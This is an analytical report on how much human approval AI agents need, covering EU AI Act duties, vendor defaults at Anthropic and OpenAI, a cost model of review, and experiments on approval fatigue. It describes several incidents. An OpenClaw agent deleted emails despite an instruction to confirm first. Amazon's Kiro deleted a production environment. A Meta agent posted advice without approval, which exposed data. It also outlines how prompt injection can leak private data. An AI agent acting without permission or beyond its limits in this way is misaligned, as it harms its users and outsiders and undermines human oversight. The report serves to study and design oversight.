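The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Those duties would not normally apply to an agent that organizes files on a shared drive.

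Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that those people can understand its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

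Under the EU AI Act, an employer using an agent to rank applicants would need a trained person who could reject the ranking, and a log of how the system had operated. That person wouldn't necessarily have to approve each time the agent opened a CV. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

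These duties don't bind anyone yet, because EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They may be why a company is preparing its logs, but they can't have forced it to require approvals in 2026.

These rules require records broadly but prior consent only for particular acts. A regulated firm that makes its staff approve every step an agent takes usually does more than the rules require. It may have good reasons, including the fear of having to explain to a regulator why nobody was monitoring the agent.

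### Companies that have given up step-by-step approval

Some enterprises have moved away from approving each action, at least for software. Garner Health, which helps people with employer health plans find doctors, made automatic review the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic says this gave Garner one company-wide way of developing software that no longer depended on hand-written lists of permitted commands. An administrator made the decision for everyone, so it's better evidence of what the organisation wanted than employees' individual choices would be.

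Garner Health works in a heavily regulated industry, yet it chose fewer approvals. That's consistent with the health-data rules, but Anthropic's account covers only writing software, which is different from letting an agent act freely on patient records.

At Gusto, which sells payroll software, the pressure for automatic review came from engineers who were starting to bypass the checks. The company's realistic choice was therefore between automatic review and having more and more engineers work with no check at all. A strict approval policy can be riskier than a looser one if staff evade it.

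Two other companies have moved human approval from each command to the end of the job. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers find finished code changes to review in the morning. At Adobe, an agent builds and checks pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages, and engineers then review its changes.

Anthropic picked these four customers for a product announcement, so they can't show how common the practice is. They do show that enterprises disagree about approvals, and that a company can want fewer approvals without wanting an unsupervised agent. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the kind of work that divided VentureBeat's respondents.

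## Do the groups differ in appetite or in what they stand to lose?

A hobbyist who lets an agent run freely at home looks bolder than a bank that has a person approve each payment its agent makes. The two may differ in risk appetite, meaning how much expected loss a customer will accept for a given gain. Or they may have the same appetite and differ only in exposure, meaning how much each stands to lose if the agent does harm. A company choosing defaults would want to know which explanation is right.

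### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose someone has to decide whether to review an agent's action before it runs. The review is worth it to that person if

c < p × d × s × L

c is the cost of the review, p is the chance that the action is harmful, and d is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action. L is the loss a harmful action would cause, and s is the share of it that the chooser bears. The right-hand side is the loss the chooser can expect to avoid through the review.

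Suppose a review takes 15 seconds, which costs $0.25 at $60 an hour. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones.

| Who chooses | Loss from a harmful action (L) | Share the chooser bears (s) | Expected saving from review | Choice when review costs $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $500 | All of it | $0.025 | Skip |
| Firm | $2 million | All of it | $100 | Review |
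| Employee of that firm | $2 million | One thousandth | $0.10 | Skip |

The hobbyist, the firm and the employee all count a dollar of expected loss as a dollar's cost, so they have the same appetite for risk. With these values, review is worth its cost only when the chooser personally stands to lose more than $5,000. That is true of the firm, which could lose $2 million, but not of the hobbyist, who could lose $500, or the employee, who could lose $2,000.

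Appetites would have to differ enormously to reverse these choices. The hobbyist would start reviewing only if each dollar of expected loss felt like more than ten dollars, and the firm would stop only if a dollar felt like less than a quarter of a cent.

The numbers are invented, and $2 million is far too much for a typical harmful action. An agent taking 1,000 actions a day would cost the firm that sum every ten days. L should be the average loss from harmful actions of a particular kind. For edits that version control can undo, the average is probably well below $5,000, so even a large firm should allow them without approval. For payments or deletions on a live system, it could be far higher. A firm that followed the rule would therefore want approvals for only a few kinds of action, which is roughly how the companies in EY's survey used agents.

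The time a review takes also varies. Fifteen seconds is about right for someone already at the keyboard, but people often want agents to work while they do something else. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on developers who build websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep. If an agent stops to ask a question just after its owner has gone to bed, the work waits until morning. If avoiding that delay is worth $10 to the owner, review is worthwhile only when the owner stands to lose more than $200,000. So some people may skip approvals to avoid the delay, rather than because they want more autonomy or have less to lose.

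Cheaper review has the opposite effect. If an automatic check cost one cent per action and caught the same share of harmful actions, it would be worth having even for the hobbyist. Developers could therefore move from bypass mode to automatic review without becoming more cautious.

### Employees and employers

In the table, the firm and its employee face the same agent, action and $2 million loss, but they make opposite choices because the employee benefits from finishing sooner while the employer pays for nearly all of the damage. Much of the apparent disagreement between developers and enterprises could come from this split, since many of those developers work for enterprises.

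An employer can try to raise the employee's share of the loss. If a $2 million accident gave an employee a one-in-ten chance of losing a job they valued at $50,000, their expected loss would be $5,000, just enough to make reviewing break even. The Meta executive who threatened people's jobs over OpenClaw was raising their share this way. The threat works only if the employer can find out what happened, which is one reason a company might want an audit trail even for actions nobody has to approve.

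Employees can avoid the company's rules by using a personal account or an agent the company never approved. The soundest recent evidence comes from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as described in its announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), and in coverage of the study. The share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. The announcement's summary calls all of this unapproved use, but the study counted regular users "authorized or not", according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). The more useful figure is that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts.

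That figure comes from 2025 data and covers AI tools in general, so many of these people may only have been asking a chatbot questions. Using a personal account also isn't always against the rules.

Surveys give similar results. The identity company Okta found that 52% of workers used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, and *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees use unapproved agents. But that figure is an estimate by 1,725 data security leaders, surveyed in July and August 2025, and employees have good reason to hide unapproved use from them.

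Employees who go around their employer to use AI don't necessarily have a taste for risk. If their employer provides nothing, they aren't choosing between a supervised agent and an unsupervised one. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) describes a survey of 1,020 employees by the careers site Resume Now, in which 41% had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employer and 76% used AI tools they had found themselves.

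Employers aren't consistently the careful side either. In IBM's latest study of data breaches, only 38% of organisations required IT department approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026).

Senior people may even be the most willing to take security risks with AI. The software company Teramind reported that 69% of top executives put speed before security when using AI, compared with 37% of staff. This evidence is weak because, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, so it's unclear where the figure for ordinary staff came from.

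Even if the gap is real, it may not reflect a difference in appetite. For an executive whose time is worth $600 an hour, a 15-second review costs $2.50, so it is worth doing only if the executive personally stands to lose more than $50,000. Executives may also be harder to discipline, which would lower their share of any loss.

### Three accidents and who bore the loss

Summer Yue, the safety director at Meta, lost hundreds of emails in an OpenClaw accident that went viral in February 2026. OpenClaw had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and Yue had come to trust it with small tasks. She then used it on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages anyway, and she ran to a Mac to stop it.

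The likely cause was the size of the inbox. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software compresses the earlier part. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes this as the probable explanation, and the instruction to ask first seems to have been lost. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

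Nearly all of the loss fell on Yue. Ahmed (2026) points out in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the inbox may have mattered greatly only to its owner. Yue is therefore a good example of someone who bears nearly all of a small loss, but not of someone who wanted no approvals, because she asked for them. She made that request only in the conversation, and no separate software enforced it. Once the agent lost track of the request, nobody reviewed anything and d was zero.

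In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

Amazon disputes the emphasis, blaming a person who misconfigured the permissions and saying that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon calls the interruption brief, without saying how long it lasted, and says no customers contacted the company about it. Both accounts can be true, because loose permissions allowed the deletion, but the agent chose to carry it out.

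Amazon had to repair the damage and was embarrassed, and some customers temporarily lost a billing tool. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the engineers suffered much. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The reviews take up engineers' time and mostly benefit Amazon, as one would expect when the firm has more to lose than its staff. But Amazon had also encouraged use of the tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a leadership goal of 80% weekly use.

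In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

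In Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Meta confirmed the unapproved post and said it had no evidence that employees had accessed the data. An employee said that other security issues had made the incident worse, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Requiring approval for the post might not have helped much, because the engineer would have had to notice that the advice was wrong.

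Meta had to deal with the breach, but the exposed data belonged to its users as well as to the company, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists both as harmed. The users had no say in whether an engineer's agent could post on a forum.

### Losses that nobody counts

When a company decides which agent actions need approval, it may not count the money or privacy that people outside the company could lose. Suppose a leaked file would cost a firm $3,000 and its clients $57,000. With the same values for p and d, a review would save $3 in expected losses overall but only $0.15 for the firm, so the firm would skip the review if it cost $0.25.

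Hobbyists can harm outsiders too. Another OpenClaw user's agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to contacts, according to the Daily Star. Krebs on Security reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly wrote on X that an attacker who reached a badly configured OpenClaw installation could impersonate its owner to friends and colleagues.

Laws, contracts and lawsuits can move some of these losses back onto the company. Brooke Johnson, the chief legal officer of the software company Ivanti, told Axios that companies will answer for their agents as they do for their employees. A hospital that expects to pay for its patients' losses stands to lose more than an unregulated firm with the same data, so it should want more review even if its managers have the same appetite.

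Companies can also shift losses to others by blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, calls this "accountability laundering". If the excuse works, the company bears less of the loss and has less reason to review the agent's work.

### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows p, the chance that an action is harmful, but an agent's track record can put an upper limit on it. A common statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. An agent's owner would therefore need to see around 30,000 harmless actions in a row to be that confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful. The firm in the table should keep reviewing until harmful actions are rarer than one in 4 million, which would take about 12 million harmless actions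 in a row to confirm.

Even those figures are useful only if future actions resemble past ones. Yue couldn't tell from a test inbox how the agent would behave in one big enough to make it lose its instructions.

Removing review might also raise p, because people who stop reading prompts may hand over bigger jobs or broader permissions. The programmer Simon Willison warns that an attacker can trick an agent into leaking private data if the agent has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. Such agents also become more worthwhile to attack as more people run them without checks, so one user's settings could make everybody's agents slightly less safe.

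In Anthropic's test, the chance of catching a harmful action fell as the number of prompts rose. A firm that reviews every action because each review looks worthwhile on its own may therefore catch very few harmful ones.

Averages also hide rare disasters. Imagine that 999 out of 1,000 harmful actions cost $100 each and the other costs $2 million. The average is about $2,100, below the $5,000 threshold, so under the rule the firm should skip review. That may be fine for Amazon, but a startup that can't survive a $2 million loss should consider more than the average. Appetite and exposure are hard to separate here. The startup may have the same attitude to risk as Amazon but behave more cautiously because it has less money to fall back on.

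In IBM's study, a data breach costs about $6 million on average. An employee who bore a thousandth of that would stand to lose $6,000, which should be just enough to make them choose to review. Most agent mistakes don't cause a breach, but the example shows how easily the employee's choice can change.

The formula also leaves out the value of an audit trail. A record can reduce L by helping a firm find and repair the damage sooner. It can settle who pays, and over time it gives the firm a better estimate of p. The law may require a regulated firm to keep the record, whatever the agent does. So the rule can explain why a firm drops approvals for some actions, but not why it still insists on logging them.

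### What would show a real difference in appetite?

The best evidence would come from an experiment that gave everyone the same exposure. Researchers could ask hobbyists, professional developers and bank staff to run the same agent on the same task, and tell them how often it makes harmful mistakes. They could give each person the same amount of money to lose, then raise that amount until people started reviewing the agent's work. If bank staff started at $1,000 and hobbyists at $10,000, their appetites would differ. If both started at about the same amount, exposure would be the better explanation for how they behave elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this.

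AI companies could partly answer this question from their own records. Some developers have both a personal account and a work account without administrator limits. If the same person skips approvals at home and keeps them at work, appetite can't explain the difference. Insurance would be another test, since it lowers a firm's share of the loss without changing how the agent behaves. A firm that loosened its approvals after buying cover had probably been worried about what it stood to lose.

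For now, what each stands to lose explains most of the contrast between companies and their own developers, without assuming that either is unusually bold or timid. This explanation works less well for some OpenClaw users. James Wilson, the enterprise technology editor of the security show *Risky Business*, won't use these agents without isolating them first, but thinks a lot of people run them directly on their laptops. Anyone who does that when the agent can reach their email, passwords and private messages has far more than $500 to lose.

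Some users may have a larger appetite for risk, but others have probably misjudged the danger. O'Reilly's quick search found hundreds of OpenClaw installations exposed online, where a stranger could read every credential the agent used, with no obvious benefit to their owners. Researchers could test whether the owners understood the risk by warning them and counting how many left the installation open anyway.

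## What defaults does each group get, and how have they moved?

Many customers never open an agent's settings, so they get the vendor's defaults. In Anthropic's products, individuals and small teams now mostly start with automatic review, while large companies mostly start with human approval. OpenAI's tiers differ more in whether an agent is on at all than in how it starts work. In 2026, OpenAI turned on two new agents for Enterprise customers whose administrators hadn't opted out.

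The table shows the latest published defaults at the two companies as of early December 2026.

| Product and plan | Is it on? | How does new work start? | What can an administrator fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individual plans | Once installed | Automatic review | No administrator |
| Claude Code, Team | Once installed | Automatic review | Whether members can use auto mode |
| Claude Code, Enterprise and API | Once installed | Approvals, with auto mode optional | Same as Team |
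| Cowork, individual plans | Yes | Automatic review, phased in from late October | No administrator |
| Cowork, Team | Yes, including in the cloud | Changing from approvals to automatic review | Access to Cowork, the cloud and automatic review |
| Cowork, Enterprise | Yes, but not in the cloud; off under HIPAA settings | Approvals, except in the Chrome side panel | Same as Team, with some limits by role |
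| Codex | Once installed | Sandbox, with approvals for going outside it | On Business and Enterprise: sandbox, approvals, network and commands |
| Workspace agents, Enterprise | Off at launch | Approval for actions that change something, unless the builder removes it | Who builds agents, and which apps and actions they can use |
| ChatGPT Work, Enterprise | Yes, since July | Approval for important actions | Access by role, and when connected apps must ask |
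| Dots, Plus and Pro | Once the user creates one | The user's rules and an automatic check; approval for purchases | No administrator |
| Dots, Enterprise | Since November, once a member creates one | The member's rules and an automatic check | Access by role |

Anthropic's individual plans are Pro, Max and Ultra, and OpenAI's main ones are Plus and Pro. Anthropic's Team and OpenAI's Business plans are mostly for smaller organisations. Hobbyists have no separate row because they use the individual plans and start with the same settings as everyone else on them. A hobbyist who wants fewer checks has to pick a looser mode or a different product, such as OpenClaw.

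### Claude Code's new default reached individuals first

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, an early version for customers to try. It offered the mode first on the Team plan and said Enterprise and API customers would get it within days. The mode was initially off by default. Developers had to start Claude Code with a special switch and then select the mode, and in the desktop app someone had to enable it. Administrators could also block it in the terminal.

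The default rolled out in a different order. From 14 August, new sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless someone had chosen another default. According to Anthropic, people who had saved a different default might see a one-time question about switching, and nothing changed for Team members whose administrator had set one. Enterprise customers, API customers and companies that buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud still had to opt in. Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change, and planned to extend the default to these customers within about a month.

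Anthropic seems to have missed that target, at least for Enterprise. On 22 October, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default for their organisations, and it doesn't appear to have announced the switch since. Some organisations could have received the email and switched without any public sign. But as of early December, an Enterprise developer probably starts with approvals unless an administrator has chosen auto mode for everyone.

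Businesses therefore got the option first and individuals got the default first, with the Team plan in the first group both times. A ten-person company on the Team plan now starts with the same default as a hobbyist. If it keeps clients' records, it may have much more to lose than the hobbyist, so the plan a customer buys only roughly indicates how much it has at risk.

The August change gave some developers' agents more autonomy and may have given others less. Developers who had been approving each command lost most of the prompts. Those with a standing rule that allowed every Python command may have gained a check, because Claude Code sets such broad rules aside in auto mode so that the commands don't skip the reviewer. The rules come back when the user switches to another mode.

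Such broad rules were common by then, and many people who had written them would have noticed only that the remaining prompts had disappeared. People who had saved bypass mode as their default could keep it.

Auto mode is also stricter than manual approval in one way. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A developer who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own actions to those the reviewer never approves.

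### Cowork treats Team and Enterprise differently

In the same October update, Anthropic announced that auto mode (labeled "Automatically approve" in Cowork's menu) would become the default the following week in most of its apps on individual and Team plans. A month later, Anthropic still described the change on Team plans as under way, so some Team members probably still had to approve actions by default well into November. Members who had already picked a mode kept it.

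An organisation has two switches for this. One lets members use "Automatically approve", and the other makes new tasks start in it. Both are on unless an owner turns them off. On Enterprise plans the second switch has very little effect for now, because nearly all new tasks start in "Manually approve" anyway. But if Anthropic extends the new default to Enterprise, organisations that have left the second switch on will presumably move to automatic review. An owner who wants to keep manual approval can turn that switch off in advance.

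The exception is the Chrome side panel, where the agent works in the member's own browser. New tasks there already start in "Automatically approve", even on Enterprise plans. This is an odd place for the looser setting because a browser exposes the agent to prompt injection, although Anthropic blocks some high-risk sites and runs a safety check on every action. Enterprise members can't use the panel until an owner has enabled both the Chrome extension and cloud sessions. An owner who enables them may not realise that panel tasks start with fewer approvals than tasks elsewhere.

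Cloud sessions are on by default for Team and off for Enterprise. They let a task continue on Anthropic's computers after the member closes their laptop, and let scheduled tasks run with no device online. An Enterprise owner has to turn cloud sessions on and then grant them to a group of staff. Until then, the agent works on the member's own computer, with its code in an isolated virtual machine.

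By default, a Team customer gets an agent that can work while nobody is at the computer and, once the new default arrives, without asking for most approvals, while an Enterprise customer gets one that runs on a member's machine and asks for approval. These defaults are about as far apart as Anthropic's settings allow with Cowork turned on.

Where Cowork is off because of HIPAA settings, turning it on doesn't by itself bring it under the organisation's HIPAA contract with Anthropic. The account's primary owner must also apply a special configuration, which brings desktop app sessions under the contract. Anthropic makes cloud sessions unavailable under this configuration, and even the customer's administrator can't enable them.

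The same customers can get more complete records by turning on Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for retrieving members' activity. Anthropic then captures Cowork sessions that run on members' computers. The organisation can retrieve only the most recent 30 days through the API, so a hospital that needs a longer audit trail has to keep copies.

#### Approvals for connected systems

Team and Enterprise also share a default for connectors, which link Cowork to services such as a customer database. Members have to approve any connector tool that can change something, and by default that approval lasts for one task at most. The button for approving a tool in all tasks is greyed out, and Cowork ignores any such approvals that members saved earlier.

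The approval rule also applies to some tools that only read data. Cowork exempts such a tool if the connector labels it as read-only, but most connectors that companies build for themselves don't. Staff at a firm with its own connector may therefore have to approve harmless searches, which is likely to teach them to click without reading. The firm could fix this by labelling the tools properly, but an owner under pressure from annoyed staff might instead allow permanent approvals for every connector, including those that can delete records.

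On Enterprise plans the strictest setting wins, so giving someone a more generous role can't get around this limit.

### Codex separates limits from starting values

Besides the "requirements" that users can't override, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes "managed defaults", which are starting values that users can change.

Suppose a bank wants its developers to keep Codex in the sandbox. If it sets the sandbox as a managed default, every session starts there, even if a developer chose a different setting at launch. The developer can still change the setting during the session, and the bank's choice returns only when Codex next starts. If the bank makes the sandbox a requirement, a developer who types `--yolo` gets a permitted setting instead and a notice.

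OpenAI's sample default settings for Codex are cautious. Codex can edit files in the project it is working on, but it has no network access and asks before doing anything more. OpenAI recommends settings like these for most users and advises allowing full access only in controlled containers, which are isolated environments on a computer.

A company can require automatic review, which prevents its developers from choosing to approve the reviewed actions themselves, so administrator limits don't always increase human approval. With rules for individual commands, an administrator can make Codex ask before running a command or refuse to run it, but can't let the command run without asking.

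Companies can also vary the limits by machine. In one of OpenAI's examples, Codex is read-only by default but can edit files on designated development machines. It is sensible to allow more autonomy on a disposable machine, where a mistake does little harm. However, Codex recognises the machines by name, and OpenAI warns that a name doesn't prove which machine it is.

The limits have gaps that an administrator could easily miss. If a company writes one set of requirements for engineers and another for contractors, an engineer who is also a contractor gets only the first set that matches. If the first set restricts the sandbox and the second restricts approvals, the restriction on approvals won't apply to that person.

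A failed download can also remove the limits. On Business and Enterprise plans, Codex can download an organisation's requirements from OpenAI and save a copy. According to OpenAI's description in June, if the download fails and there is no valid saved copy, Codex runs without them. A company can reduce this risk by also installing the requirements directly on each computer, which would be wise for a regulated firm that has promised its auditors that no developer can leave the sandbox.

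Administrators' changes to Codex's policies are now recorded too, in audit logs that OpenAI added in September, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. If someone relaxed a limit the day before an accident, an investigator can find out who did it.

### Employees who build agents for their colleagues

The person who works with Codex usually shares control of it with an administrator. OpenAI's workspace agents add another person, the employee who builds the agent for others to run. By default, these agents need a person's approval before they change anything in another system, but the builder can alter this default.

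For example, someone in the personnel department could build an agent that updates staff records, get tired of the approvals and remove them. Colleagues who later use the agent would be giving it autonomy without having chosen to. The administrator can prevent this by withholding the ability to change records or by restricting which values the agent may enter. These controls have to be in place before the builder's decision does damage, and OpenAI advises companies to define rules for review, approval and rollback before they release such agents widely.

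Responsibility is harder to trace when people use a workspace agent in Slack. Slack can't pause the agent while each person logs in to the systems it needs, so the agent generally uses a connection that belongs to the builder or to the agent itself. An employee could then trigger a change that their own access wouldn't allow.

Eligible OpenAI customers can export logs of each run, including the agent's messages and its requests to other systems, in files that nobody can alter. OpenAI aims to record 99% of events in the log within 30 minutes, which is quick enough for an investigation but usually too late to stop the agent.

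### OpenAI gives companies and individuals similar rules for apps

OpenAI's defaults for apps connected to ChatGPT hardly differ between tiers. In June it gave workspace administrators three choices: ChatGPT can always ask before using an app, ask before making any change, or ask only before "important actions". Under the last option, which is the default, ChatGPT can read from an app without asking, but must ask before an action that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

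The default on personal accounts is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the example of health data, which ChatGPT can use in an answer without asking but can't email to a running partner unless the user agrees. The setting for company accounts has a different name, and OpenAI may draw the line in slightly different places, but both settings let the agent read freely and stop it before the riskier actions. The main difference is that a company can make the rule stricter for all its staff.

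The default for health data has moved towards autonomy. Until September, ChatGPT didn't apply the general default to newly connected health data. When OpenAI changed this, it said more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time.

Some features have stricter defaults. When OpenAI let ChatGPT send messages through Apple's Messages app, it made the user approve the text and recipients by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* add that administrators can turn the feature off. Sending a message fits OpenAI's description of an important action because a message sent to the wrong person is hard to take back.

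### Two weeks to say no

In July, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks such as researching a subject and writing a report. On web and mobile, Enterprise and university customers first got a two-week preview with the agent off. The agent then turned on automatically for every organisation that hadn't opted out.

OpenAI had announced a similar schedule in June for an improved version of ChatGPT's memory. Under this arrangement, a company gets the new agent unless an administrator notices the announcement and acts in time to keep the old setting.

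#### How dots came on

The default setting for OpenAI's dots changed from off to on in seven weeks. When dots launched on 29 September, Enterprise customers could join a beta that was off by default. *Introducing dots* described them as always-on agents, and OpenAI gave each one its own cloud computer so that it could keep working between conversations.

A two-week preview for administrators began on 4 November. During the preview, members could have a dot only if an administrator allowed it for their role. The default was due to reverse on 18 November, after which eligible members could have a dot unless an administrator had opted out, according to OpenAI help pages quoted in Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026).

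Other published dates are later. On 2 December, OpenAI described dots as on by default for Enterprise without saying when this had started. Ortiz reported the same day that dots would be turned on by default on 13 January. The January date most likely comes from the billing schedule. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) found that OpenAI had postponed the first charges by eight weeks without changing when dots would be turned on by default. If so, dots had already been on for two weeks when OpenAI mentioned it, and 13 January is only the last free day.

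When dots are "on", members have permission to create one, but none exists until a member goes through the setup, so "on" means less than it does for some products. After setup, a dot can connect to the member's apps, do research in the background and start work that the company pays for. OpenAI already bills separately for tasks that a dot hands to Codex or ChatGPT Work.

Administrators can allow dots for some roles and not others. A member can have a dot if any of their roles allows it, even if another role forbids it, so an administrator who turns dots off for the finance team should check what other roles its members hold. In OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, by contrast, the restriction takes precedence.

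#### What dots still have to ask about

A purchase through Wallet is the clearest example of an action that needs approval. OpenAI has announced Wallet only for individual subscribers, so this approval protects consumers' cards but not yet company accounts.

For other actions, OpenAI says a separate automatic check runs before a dot acts, in addition to the user's custom rules. A dot working through connected apps would presumably also have to ask before important actions, since that is ChatGPT's general default. How often a dot asks could vary a good deal between two colleagues in the same office, because each writes their own rules.

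In early December OpenAI began adding an activity view to its mobile app, where Plus and Pro users can watch a dot's background tasks, redirect them or stop them. Experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise their agents in much the same way, but this approach is less suited to an agent whose selling point is that it works while its owner does something else.

### Some defaults stayed cautious, or became more so

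OpenAI keeps some features off for organisations until an administrator turns them on. Employees can build small websites with ChatGPT, but on Enterprise plans they can't publish them publicly unless an administrator has allowed it. Scheduled tasks that start when something changes in a connected app are also off by default in Enterprise, university and healthcare workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*.

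These choices don't seem to follow a single principle. There are good reasons to keep public websites and email-triggered tasks off, because public websites can leak confidential material and email-triggered tasks start without anyone asking. But a dot also looks for work without anyone asking, and OpenAI turned dots on.

Regulated customers get stricter defaults within the Enterprise tier. OpenAI leaves the improved memory off by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces, and tells administrators that its healthcare contract doesn't cover the feature. Anthropic takes a similar approach to Cowork, so at both companies a hospital that keeps the default settings starts with fewer features than an ordinary large firm.

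In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with extra monitoring for cases in which an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. If the monitoring detects a possible misunderstanding, ChatGPT may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide how to proceed. OpenAI didn't describe the check as limited to a particular plan, so an individual who has turned off as many approvals as possible could still have to respond before the agent continues.

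## Are fewer approvals less safe?

Since August, individuals and small teams using Claude Code have started with fewer approvals than before. How much protection they lost depends on how many harmful actions they had been stopping. Someone who approves nearly everything without reading it loses little protection by turning the prompts off. If that person moves to automatic review, they may even be safer than a colleague who still approves every prompt unread, and it would then be wrong to call them "least cautious".

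### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

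Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also suggests how much a person adds to automatic review. Testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

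A check that refused everything would have scored 100%, so judging auto mode also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless work, which the experiment didn't measure. But in March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actions from its own staff's work and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The earlier calculation found that a review is worth its cost when more than $5,000 is at stake, assuming the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $18,000. For an automatic check that costs a cent and catches 89%, it is about $110.

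### Why did so many testers approve it?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after seeing too many of them. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would produce that pattern, but people who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so some testers in the 5% group could have been careless from the start.

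About five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue within the session can't explain those early approvals. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) review older research showing that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and that repeated security warnings can dull attention. From their own interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, they conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that products therefore shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

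The testers also weren't guarding their own files or their employer's database, so a wrong click did them no harm. People protecting something they care about would probably do better than 13.6%.

But low stakes can't be the whole explanation either, because people in two independent experiments had just as little to lose and did much better.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Thirty of the 34 people in this group allowed one fairly harmless action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%.

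In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

In both experiments, the participants' main job was to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task. Harmful requests were also common in both experiments, and people stay alert much more easily when every second or third request is bad. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. This is closer to what developers face, so Anthropic's experiment is probably the more realistic test of attention, even though its stakes were unrealistically low.

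### Better prompts help, but fewer may not be enough

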